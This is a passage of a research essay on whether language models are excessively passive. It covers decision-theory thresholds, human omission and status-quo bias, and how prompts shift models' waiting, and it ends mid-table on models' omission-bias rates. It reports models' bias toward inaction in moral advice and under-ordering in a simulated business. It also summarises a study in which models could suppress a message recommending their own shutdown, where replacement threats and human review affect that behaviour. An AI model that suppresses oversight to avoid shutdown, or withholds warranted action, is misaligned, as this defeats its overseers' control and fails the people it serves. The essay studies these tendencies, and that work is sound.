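# Do language models fail to act when they should, and what does prompting change?

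## What counts as excessive passivity

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had the language model Mistral-Small play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over early twentieth-century Europe with armies and fleets. Under their baseline prompt, 58.9% of its orders were holds, which keep a unit where it is.

Passivity here means choosing to wait, hold, defer or leave the default in place when an action is available. A model can be passive in a board game, but also when it gives moral advice and recommends leaving things alone, or when it runs a simulated shop and orders too little stock. Passivity is excessive when acting has the higher expected value by the standard the task sets. Expected value is the average result over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Models can also make the opposite mistake, by acting when they should wait or answering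 when they do not know.

An assistant's passivity could come from the base model, post-training or the system prompt. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training, which includes learning from human ratings, turns it into an assistant. A system prompt is text that whoever runs the assistant places before the conversation to set its role and rules. A tendency from training may be deeply ingrained, or it may be a default that a few words can override, and observing behaviour under a single prompt can't show which.

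### Five reasons for doing nothing

A model may not act because it prefers inaction, has good reason to be cautious, lacks the knowledge to answer, cannot produce a valid action, or refuses on safety grounds. These cases look much alike from outside but need different remedies. Prompting a model to act more boldly does not fix output that the software cannot read, and it makes a model guess when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

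Inability is easy to overlook because the software around a model often turns a failure into inaction. In Diplomacy, a unit without an order holds by default, according to the summary of the rules in *DipLLM* (2025), a study of a model trained for the game. If a model takes longer than 30 seconds or writes a malformed or illegal order, Duffy and colleagues' software tries again and then enters a hold. The game engine rejected 6 to 14% of orders in their comparison of models. Some holds are therefore errors, but at that rate errors probably explain only a minority of Mistral-Small's holds.

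Abstention means declining to answer, or handing a decision to someone else, because confidence is too low. *AbstentionBench* (2025) is a test built around questions that have no good answer, where abstention is the correct response. Its grading instructions count both "I don't know" and replies that point out a flaw in the question as abstention.

A safety refusal can sound similar but has a different reason, and there is some evidence that the difference exists inside models too. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) isolated one pattern of internal activity linked to abstention and another linked to refusal, then added each while models answered a question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). With the abstention pattern added, Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person, and with the refusal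 pattern it replied, "I can't provide information on that."

Scoring has to reflect these distinctions. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), which asks models questions that an image cannot settle, counts refusals for lack of evidence separately from other refusals and flags replies that both refuse and attempt an answer. Such mixed replies make passivity harder to count. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which presents a scheme for classifying refusals, found that models often announce a refusal and then comply, or agree and then don't comply. It therefore scores whether the model carried out the request, regardless of what it announced.

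That leaves justified caution and a preference for inaction, and telling those two apart takes some arithmetic.

### The decision rule

Suppose an action succeeds with probability *p*. Success brings a gain *B*, failure brings a loss *L*, and not acting costs *D*, the cost of delay. On average acting is worth *pB* − (1−*p*)*L*, while waiting is worth −*D*. Acting is better when

*pB* − (1−*p*)*L* > −*D*

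Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B*+*L*) > *L* − *D*, which is the same as

*p* > (*L*−*D*)/(*B*+*L*)

An action that gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails loses 6 on average when its chance of success is 0.6. If waiting loses nothing, acting is better only when the chance of success is above 30/40, or 0.75, so waiting is right even though the action would probably succeed. If waiting loses 10, that threshold falls to 20/40, or 0.5, and waiting is excessive. Acting is better whenever waiting loses more than 6.

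| Chance of success | Average value of acting | Better choice if delay is free | Better choice if delay costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | wait | wait |
| 0.6 | −6 | wait | act |
| 0.8 | 2 | act | act |

So counting how often a model waits is not enough to show that it is too passive. At *p* = 0.6, waiting is right when delay is free and wrong when delay costs 10, and a model that acts at 0.6 when delay is free is acting too soon. The model also has to estimate *p* itself. If it estimates a true 0.6 as 0.45, it will wait when delay costs 10, having reasoned correctly from a bad estimate. Such a model is underconfident, but it may have no bias toward inaction.

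Often the agent can also ask before acting. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models the choice between acting and asking by expected regret, which is how much one stands to lose by acting now rather than with full information. In the example where delay loses 10, suppose a question would reveal whether the action will succeed, and the answer would arrive before the 10 is lost. The agent then acts in the 60% of cases where the action will succeed and accepts the loss of 10 in the rest, for an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Acting without asking averages −6, so the question is worth asking if asking it causes a loss of less than 8.

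People behave roughly this way. In one of their experiments, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave about 120 participants requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!", set in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. Across the scenarios, some uncertainty about the request raised the rating for asking a clarifying question by about 20 points, and more uncertainty added almost nothing. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating for asking rose by another 4 or 5 points and the rating for acting directly fell by about 7. Participants rated doing nothing far below both asking and acting. They mostly opened the cabinet when there was only one, and caution mostly led them to ask.

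Few real tasks specify all four quantities, so researchers need another standard. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, define a model's bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from a correct answer that one can compute. This strict definition works for puzzles with a known solution. For messier tasks, researchers can compare models with a simple fixed policy. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) compares agents that buy produce in a simulated business with a fixed buying rule. Every model in the behavioural analysis bought 5 to 42% less than the rule did, and models often wrote down a relevant diagnosis without changing their later purchases. Smaller orders might be prudent, so this result alone would leave room for doubt. But when the researchers replayed episodes with the noted orders placed, net value rose by 1.3 to 2.7%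 of sales. I think the replay is the more convincing evidence because it tests the missing action directly.

### Omission bias and status quo bias

If a model's failure to act isn't explained by a good reason, ignorance, an error or a refusal, the remaining explanation is a preference for inaction itself. Psychologists have documented two versions of this preference in people.

For testing models, omission bias means preferring inaction even when the question is reframed so that inaction leads to the opposite outcome. Research on humans began with moral judgement. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told 57 students about John, a club tennis player due to meet Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl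 orders it himself and John keeps quiet, knowing that a warning would have stopped him. John wants and gets the same result in both endings, yet 37 of the 57 students rated the harmful silence as less bad than the harmful advice. Only one rated the silence as worse.

The bias also affects people's own choices, though more weakly. When Spranca and colleagues described an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment with a 15% chance, 13% of comparisons favoured doing nothing, even though it was riskier. When they swapped the two risks, only 2% favoured the riskier treatment.

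The best-known example is vaccination. *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) described a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevented it but could also kill. By the decision rule, a parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. On average, participants would accept at most about 5.5 deaths in 10,000 from the vaccine. Missing information can also deter people from acting, even when nobody can obtain it. Participants became more reluctant when told that some children were especially susceptible to the vaccine and that no test could identify them, although the overall risk was the same.

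Ritov and Baron caution that most participants show no omission bias, and that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite bias. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that vaccine reluctance is omission bias at all.

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked students how they would invest an inheritance among four options. Some were told they had inherited cash. Others were told they had inherited a portfolio already invested largely in one of the four, with insignificant costs of switching. Among students who inherited cash, 32% chose municipal bonds. That share was 47% when the inheritance was already largely in municipal bonds and 21% when it was largely in another option. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo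 bias*, repeated four of the original scenarios and found strong support for the bias in three, including the investment question.

Status quo bias and omission bias usually favour the same choice, since keeping things as they are seldom requires action. They favour different choices when the current state will change unless someone acts. For example, if an investment manager will sell someone's shares unless the owner objects, the owner must act to keep them. *Status-quo and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) used choices of this kind with 50 participants. Where a participant's choice changed with which option required action, 72% of the conflicting pairs favoured inaction. Where it changed with which option was the current state, 51% favoured the status quo, about what chance would give. Ritov and Baron concluded that at least part of the status quo bias in earlier studies was omission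 bias.

A hold in Diplomacy is both inaction and the status quo, so it cannot show which of the two a model favours. A pair of cases that reverses what happens by default can. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) asks models about a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend is waiting for an instruction to put the deer down, and the question is whether to give it. In the other, the friend will put the deer down unless stopped, and the question is whether to step in. A model that answers no both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which the paper counts as omission bias. Answering yes both times is action bias, the tendency to intervene whichever outcome intervention produces. A model that answers yes to one and no to the other has a consistent view about whether the deer should be put down.

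This test does not require a correct answer about the deer, which makes it convenient for moral questions. It also means that omission bias and excessive passivity can occur separately. The underconfident model in the earlier example waits too much but might still pass the deer test.

### Four kinds of prompt

Prompts that may reduce passivity fall into four kinds, and it matters which one an experimenter used.

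A cost-of-inaction prompt tells the model that it loses something by waiting or holding. One of the Diplomacy prompts that Duffy and colleagues wrote makes a claim about *D* with the line "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn". If the claim is true, a model that acts more after reading it may just be making better use of the facts. In the table above, a model that makes good use of learning that the loss from delay is 10 rather than 0 should switch to acting at 0.6, keep waiting at 0.4, and keep acting at 0.8.

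An instruction to act does not provide that kind of fact. "Support YOUR OWN attacks first", from another of their prompts, ranks the available orders but doesn't change the possible losses or the odds. A model that obeys a general instruction to act will also act when the probability is 0.4, and do worse as a result. More action after an instruction is therefore weak evidence that the earlier waiting was a mistake.

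A role or slogan, such as "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards", works by suggestion. It may change behaviour a lot, but it is hard to say how a sensible model should respond to it. The same prompt also contains "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", which is stated like a fact but sounds like a slogan, so real prompts do not always fit into one category.

When a task has a deadline, waiting may do almost no harm until the last moment and great harm after it, so the right response is often to wait at first and act before the deadline. A model that rushes as soon as it reads the word "deadline" makes about as bad a mistake as one that lets the deadline pass.

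Stating the harm from waiting might change a decision through loss aversion, the habit of weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, rather than through arithmetic. Spranca and colleagues consider loss aversion as one explanation for omission bias. People who treat inaction as the reference point feel harm from acting as a loss, but harm from waiting only as a missed gain. Suppose a decision-maker counts losses double. In the running example, the loss of 30 then weighs 60. If the harm from delay still weighs 10, the threshold is 50/70, or about 0.71, so the decision-maker waits at 0.6. If a prompt makes the delay feel like a loss too, its harm weighs 20 and the threshold drops to 40/70, or about 0.57, so the decision-maker acts. The stated harms are the same in both cases. An experiment can separate this effect from the effect of new information by stating the harm from waiting in both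 prompts and varying only the wording, but not if only the "improved" prompt mentions that harm.

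## How a prompt's effect can separate a deep disposition from a shallow prior

A deep disposition is a tendency that recurs across wordings, tasks and stakes, and removing it usually takes further training. A shallow learned prior is a default that a model picks up in training and follows when the context gives little guidance, and a few words can override it. If two added sentences stop a model from waiting, its tendency to wait may therefore have been shallow.

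If a prompt gets a model to act, that does not show that its tendency to wait was shallow. A model with a firm preference for waiting may also act once it learns that waiting has serious drawbacks, and an obedient model may act simply because the prompt orders it to. A tendency that survives one prompt is not necessarily deep either, because the prompt may have been weak.

### Why one prompt proves little

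Agents with stable preferences change what they do when the facts change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse knows this, going right works only 30% of the time, so the mouse should go left. It still likes cheese as much as before. Similarly, a model that acts after reading about the harm done by delay may have the same preferences it had before.

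In outcome devaluation experiments, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food worthless. The rat stops if it was pressing to get the food, but continues if pressing has become a habit. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that rats tend to look goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version for language-model agents, in which the experimenter either sets the reward to zero without saying so or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

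A model that keeps waiting however bad the stated consequences would resemble the habitual rat. Its passivity would be hard to change but would not rest on a judgement that waiting leads to better results. Sensitivity to consequences therefore separates goal-directed waiting from habitual waiting, which is different from separating deep dispositions from shallow ones. The same paper cautions that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so behaviour alone only slightly narrows the possible explanations.

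Obedience also makes a prompt's effect harder to interpret, because post-training teaches assistants to follow instructions. A model that favours waiting may still attack when ordered to, much as an employee follows a policy she dislikes. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence of its disposition, which may reappear in cases the instruction doesn't cover.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested prompts that did little to change the opposite tendency, acting too readily. The experimenters withheld evidence that three agents needed and counted how often each submitted an action anyway. An agent built on a DeepSeek model did so in 23 of 43 cases, compared with 18 when it was given a message about urgency and 21 when it was given an explicit warning about missing support. The counts for the other two agents changed by two at most. These results could reflect a deep tendency to act, but a generic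 warning may also just be a weak prompt, and 43 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Two results on risk-taking show how much depends on the choice of prompt. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites earlier work in which persona prompts changed how models described their self-control but not the risks they took in a card game. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), short statements of attitude such as "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the safer option" did change behaviour in a foraging game with predators, even though none of the statements mentioned the game. The agents' fitted risk parameter rose with the risk tolerance of the statement (rank correlation 0.92 to 0.93). An experimenter who had tried only the persona prompts might have concluded that the models' attitude to risk was fixed.

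### A simple model of waiting

A formula based on log-odds helps distinguish these explanations. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of waiting to the probability of acting. Log-odds of 0 mean the model waits half the time, and positive values mean it waits more often than it acts.

log-odds of waiting = *a* + *b* × (value of waiting − value of acting) + *c* × (wording)

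Here, *a* is how much the model leans toward waiting when waiting and acting are worth the same, and *b* is how strongly it responds to the stakes. "Wording" is 1 if the prompt contains a particular phrase that doesn't change the stakes, such as a slogan, and 0 otherwise, so *c* is the effect of that phrase.

The earlier action with a 0.6 chance of success is worth −6 on average, so waiting is worth 6 more than acting when there is no penalty for delay. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the log-odds of waiting are 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6, and the model waits 83% of the time. If the prompt includes a penalty of 10 for delay, waiting is worth 4 less than acting, the log-odds fall to 0.6, and the model waits 65% of the time. If the prompt instead includes a slogan with *c* = −1.5 and there is no penalty for delay, the log-odds are 0.1 and the model waits 52% of the time.

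The fall from 83% to 65% comes entirely from *b*. The bias toward waiting is still there, because *a* is still 1. A model with the same *b* and no bias would wait 65% of the time when delay is free and 40% when it costs 10. So although the prompt seems to have helped a lot, the passive model still waits far more than it would without the bias. The bias can also be expressed as how much worse waiting must be than acting before the model acts half the time. This is *a*/*b*, or 10 units, which here means a delay cost of 16. A model without the bias reaches that point at a delay cost of 6.

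The slogan has a bigger effect, which doesn't depend on the stakes. Its −1.5 more than cancels the *a* of 1, so *a* looks like a default that a few words can displace. The evidence would be stronger if several unrelated phrases did the same, because the model may just be obeying the slogan. The slogan could also change what the model believes about the stakes, and that part of its effect should be counted in *b*.

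One comparison between two prompts can't separate these routes. A stated delay cost of 15 lowers the log-odds by 1.5 and gives 52%, the same as the slogan. If a prompt combines a cost with a slogan, as some of the Diplomacy prompts do, the experimenter can't tell how much of the effect comes from each.

Percentages can also mislead. The slogan that lowers one model's rate of waiting from 83% to 52% would lower a rate of 98% only to 92%. The second model may look much less responsive to the slogan, but the change in log-odds is the same.

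The formula assumes, among other simplifications, that a unit of loss counts as much as a unit of gain. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) relaxes this assumption by fitting a similar logistic rule with separate weights for gains and losses, and uses their ratio to measure loss aversion. An experiment on passivity could do the same to check whether a cost-of-inaction prompt works by making the model treat delay as a loss.

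### Changing the words

The easiest test is to paraphrase the prompt. If neutral rewordings change how often the model waits as much as the "improved" prompt does, the improvement may be an accident of wording. The experimenter also has to run each prompt several times, since models often answer the same prompt differently.

Light rewording seems to have little effect on the decisions models make. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, all from about 2025, on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. That is roughly the noise level, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on unchanged text 4 to 13% of the time. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used choices such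 as whether to attend first to a watercolour or to a spaniel in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. It found no reliable shift in the choices across 262 paraphrased prompts and four models.

Questionnaire scores are more sensitive to wording than decisions in scenarios are. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five wordings of each task and found that scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing a political questionnaire in English moved the economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points. These results are a reason to measure whether a model waits rather than ask it how patient it is.

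Bigger changes in presentation have much larger effects, even when the facts stay the same. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the Reddit posts from a different point of view, 24.3% of verdicts flipped. Changing the format of the task, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, had an even larger effect, and only 67.6% of verdicts matched across the structured formats.

For passivity, the most relevant result of this kind concerns how a prompt states a probability. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on medical, financial, career and legal choices. One version of each question gave the chance of success, say 60%, and the other gave the 40% chance of not succeeding. Changing only this wording moved the advice between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases, and 98% of these changes were to or from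 "uncertain". In the most common change, a model was uncertain when it read about success but advised against acting when it read about failure.

In further tests on three of the models, Zhang and colleagues found that putting the questions in conversational language left the effect almost intact, at 34.2%. Repeated runs of the same question disagreed only 7.1% of the time. Telling the models to look past the wording to the underlying probabilities reduced the changes to 22.8%, and stating both probabilities in every prompt reduced them to 6.7%, about the level of noise. An experiment on passivity could similarly state the downsides of both waiting and acting in every version of the prompt. Because most of these scenarios had no correct answer, the reductions show that the models' advice became more consistent, but not that it became better.

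A separate control replaces the text about the downsides of inaction with unrelated text of similar length and tone, such as a remark about the weather. If the model also acts more after that, the content of the original text probably didn't cause the increase.

A test of a persuasive phrase should also include a matching phrase that favours the opposite option. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran each choice without a cue, with a cue toward one option, and with the matching cue toward the other. A typical cue was a statement that the user would be really happy if the model favoured a certain group. Such cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average in three tests, while rerunning the same prompts shifted them by 1 to 2.5 points. The fall from 83% to 65% in the worked example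 is therefore about as large as the effect of a short appeal that doesn't change the stakes.

The mirrored cues also revealed uneven responses that a single cue would have hidden. In two of the tests, a model that had seemed neutral was easier to push one way than the other in about 40% of cases. In a test about which of two groups to save, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue. A test of passivity would pair "waiting is for losers" with "rushing is for losers". A suggestible model moves both ways, whereas one with a strong leaning toward waiting might respond much more to the second cue.

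### Changing the stakes

Raising the stated loss from acting, instead of the loss from waiting, tests whether a model responds to what the prompt says or only to the mention of a loss. In the running example with free delay, suppose the prompt states that a failed action loses 50 instead of 30. Acting is then worth −14 on average, and the model in the formula waits 92% of the time, up from 83%. If a model acts more whenever a prompt sounds serious, whichever option carries the larger loss, its response to a cost-of-inaction prompt is not evidence that it weighed the losses.

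Varying the cost in steps is more informative, because it shows how a model's response changes with the cost. The table below gives the waiting rates that the formula predicts for three models.

| Stated cost of delay | Leans toward waiting, responds to the amount (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.1) | No leaning, responds to the amount (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.1) | Leans toward waiting, responds only to the mention of a cost |
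|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83% | 65% | 83% |
| 5 | 75% | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 52% |
| 20 | 40% | 20% | 52% |
| 40 | 8% | 3% | 52% |

If an experiment used only a delay cost of 10, the last model would look the most improved of the three. At a delay cost of 40, it is clearly the worst, because it still waits half the time when waiting is disastrous.

Real curves will be less tidy. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote 100 statements in seven versions each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. When models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. Against the fixed alternatives, only 59.5% of the curves rose without a dip, and the figure ranged from 10% to 80% between models. This measure is strict, since one small dip fails a whole curve,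 and most curves trended upward. A reversal between two neighbouring costs of delay is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the stakes. Experimenters need several amounts and many repetitions to estimate *b*.

### Changing the task, the length of the run and the training stage

A deep disposition should appear in tasks that have little in common. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models three tasks: steering a drone in hidden wind, assigning patients an urgency level, and dividing money among investments. They asked each model to rate the danger, then examined how it acted given that rating. This separates a model that misjudges danger from one that judges it correctly but acts cautiously.

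Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks when ranked by overall caution, which resembles *a*. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models' order by responsiveness to perceived danger, which resembles *b*, changed between tasks. Six models is a small sample, and caution is not the same as passivity, since the cautious choice with a patient is usually to treat the case as more urgent, which means doing more.

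Another study suggests that the direction of a preference is more stable across contexts than its size. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. These contexts changed preferences far more than paraphrasing did. The models still ranked outcomes in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. If passivity behaves similarly, a model might lean toward waiting in every task but need a very different expected benefit before acting in each. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a deep disposition to keep its direction across tasks, and perhaps its rank among models, but not its exact size.

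A prompt's effect may fade over a long run. Suppose a model acts boldly for the first twenty turns of a game and then drifts back to holding. An underlying tendency may have returned, or the prompt may have lost influence as more text followed it. Repeating the prompt halfway through does little to distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the model will become bold again. A better control is to include an unrelated instruction at the start, such as a rule about output format. If the model still follows the format rule on turn 60 but has gone back to holding, a general loss of influence from early instructions is a poor explanation.

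Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show when a tendency appeared, but raw waiting rates are a poor basis for comparison. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, 10.1% of the curves of the base model GLM-4.5 rose without a dip, against 79.5% for a post-trained version that answered without reasoning first. A base model that responds erratically to the stakes may wait about half the time by chance. If the post-trained version waits more, the cause could be a larger *a* or a larger *b* in situations where waiting is correct. The comparison therefore needs to vary the stakes in steps at each training stage. Evidence from training and from models' internal activity can then help explain any difference.

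### A large experiment of this design

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute applied a similar design to unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or human intentions. In one scenario, a model that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress one that recommends shutting the model down. The experiment covered 23 models, 11 such environments and 12 factors, with 628,653 samples.

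The researchers called six of the factors strategic because they affect whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals. These include a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goal and the humans' goals, and human review of its actions. The six non-strategic factors include the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to act independently or to consult humans. The researchers set each factor at random, independently of the others, so they could estimate its separate effect with a logistic regression. The regression has the same form as the formula for waiting.

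Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each group of factors improved the regression's predictions, both on its own and when added to the other. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the explained behaviour, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. The exact split means little by itself because, as UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* points out, a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. The more useful finding is that both groups matter, so neither pure calculation of consequences nor pure suggestibility describes the models well.

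Several of the individual factors have close counterparts in research on passivity. Instructions about independence, which ranged from "You Can Just Do Things" to telling the model to defer to humans, had some of the largest effects. Models mostly moved in the direction of the instruction, so the obedience problem applies here too. Whether the unsanctioned action would work, the factor closest to *b*, had only a small effect. The researchers take this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the behaviour, but note that their prompts conveyed this factor more subtly than threats and conflicts.

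The study did not set out to measure passivity, but one environment tested a form of it, because the unsanctioned behaviour there was failing to send an urgent email that the user had requested. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when their assigned goal agreed with the user's. When the goals conflicted, they often asked for clarification first, despite the deadline. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have been a harmless response to a tense situation. A count of unsent emails alone would not distinguish such a response from a preference for inaction.

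The researchers' precautions against circular analysis also apply to studies of passivity. Unsanctioned behaviour was so rare at first that they had to modify the environments until it appeared. If they had tuned only the version with a threat, removing the threat would probably have reduced the behaviour whatever the cause, because an extreme result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. They therefore tested each modification on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. The same problem arises when an experimenter tries many prompts, picks the one under which a model waits most, and then measures how much a new prompt reduces the waiting. Almost any replacement will seem to help, so the experimenter should choose the baseline prompt on one set of cases and measure the improvement on another.

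## Moral dilemmas: do models advise doing nothing?

Moral dilemmas are convenient for testing whether models prefer inaction, because a researcher can reverse which outcome happens by default while keeping the stakes the same. Models tested this way often recommend doing nothing, whichever outcome that leads to. Part of this tendency may come from a habit of answering "no" rather than a reluctance to act.

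### Asking about each dilemma twice

In the injured-deer case, Lee and colleagues reverse the default between two questions and count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. But "no" means doing nothing in both questions, so a model that answers "no" to everything gets the same score as one that prefers inaction. Two more questions would distinguish these models. In the table below, the first and third questions follow the original pair, and the second and fourth are added for illustration.

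| Situation | Question | Model that prefers inaction | Model that always says "no" | Model that wants the deer put down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting | Will you have your friend put the deer down? | no | no | yes |
| The friend is waiting | Will you leave the deer as it is? | yes | no | no |
| The friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | no | no | no |
| The friend is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | yes | no | yes |

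The two versions of a dilemma should also differ only in the default. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 write the pairs and told it never to make the other person the decision-maker's superior, since a model might then answer "no" out of deference. The pairs still don't match perfectly. A friend who is about to put the deer down has presumably concluded that this is right. In another scenario, someone has already scheduled a bank transfer to repay a relative and must decide whether to cancel it, so the default reflects that person's own earlier decision. Both details are slight reasons not to intervene, so some of the "no" answers may be sensible.

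### How models compare with people

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies in which models either advised people or predicted what a person would decide. The first compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. Thirteen of the dilemmas, including one about medically assisted suicide, required weighing good and bad consequences against a moral rule. On these 13, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a rule.

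In the other nine dilemmas, such as whether to save water during a drought, self-interest conflicted with the common good. The models gave more altruistic answers than the participants did, so they were not simply recommending whatever demands least of a person.

Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas for their second study, which was preregistered and had 474 participants. The omission bias appeared again. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so a model's advice could flip when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. In an earlier draft, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as the exception.

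The third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and again found both biases, this time in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which a roommate needs help during an important call. A typical model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. Reversing the question like this changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

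404 Media also reports an omission bias in questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. For example, if the roommate is already sitting beside you and the call hasn't begun, staying to help requires no action, and the models nearly always recommended it.

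The models' 50% and the participants' 50% probably have different causes. Suppose that a pull toward altruism and a pull toward inaction add up in log-odds, as in the formula for waiting. When altruism requires action, the two pulls oppose each other, so 50% means they are equally strong. When altruism means inaction, they combine, and the models choose inaction 99.25% of the time. That is log-odds of about 4.9, so each pull is about 2.4. If two options were otherwise equal, a model with a pull of 2.4 toward inaction would choose it about 92% of the time. This is a rough estimate from an average over four models, but it suggests a strong bias toward inaction that the models' altruism partly hides.

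In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan reports that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models for chatbot use.

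The base model alone would be weak evidence for this, because a model that answers erratically can look unbiased. Centaur is more useful because it also had further training, which suggests that not all further training produces the biases. But that training used people's choices, and a model trained to imitate people should share their smaller biases. The comparison covers only one model family and does not separate the effects of the different parts of chatbot training, such as human ratings and safety training. Other evidence from training and model internals bears on which part is responsible.

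### How often models choose inaction both times

Lee and colleagues set out to test more models on more dilemmas. They rewrote 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas from the existing MoralChoice collection, which gave them 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair in five roles, each following a different moral theory, such as utilitarianism (the right choice produces the most welfare) or Kantian ethics (the right choice follows a rule that everyone could follow). The researchers kept the 218 pairs on which at least two roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The models under test had no assigned role and had to answer with only "yes" or "no".

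Eight models took the main test, and the paper's appendix adds five more, most of them newer.

| Model | "No" both times (omission bias) | "Yes" both times (action bias) | Consistent about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
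| GLM-4.6 (appendix) | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat (appendix) | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (appendix) | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 (appendix) | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o (appendix) | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

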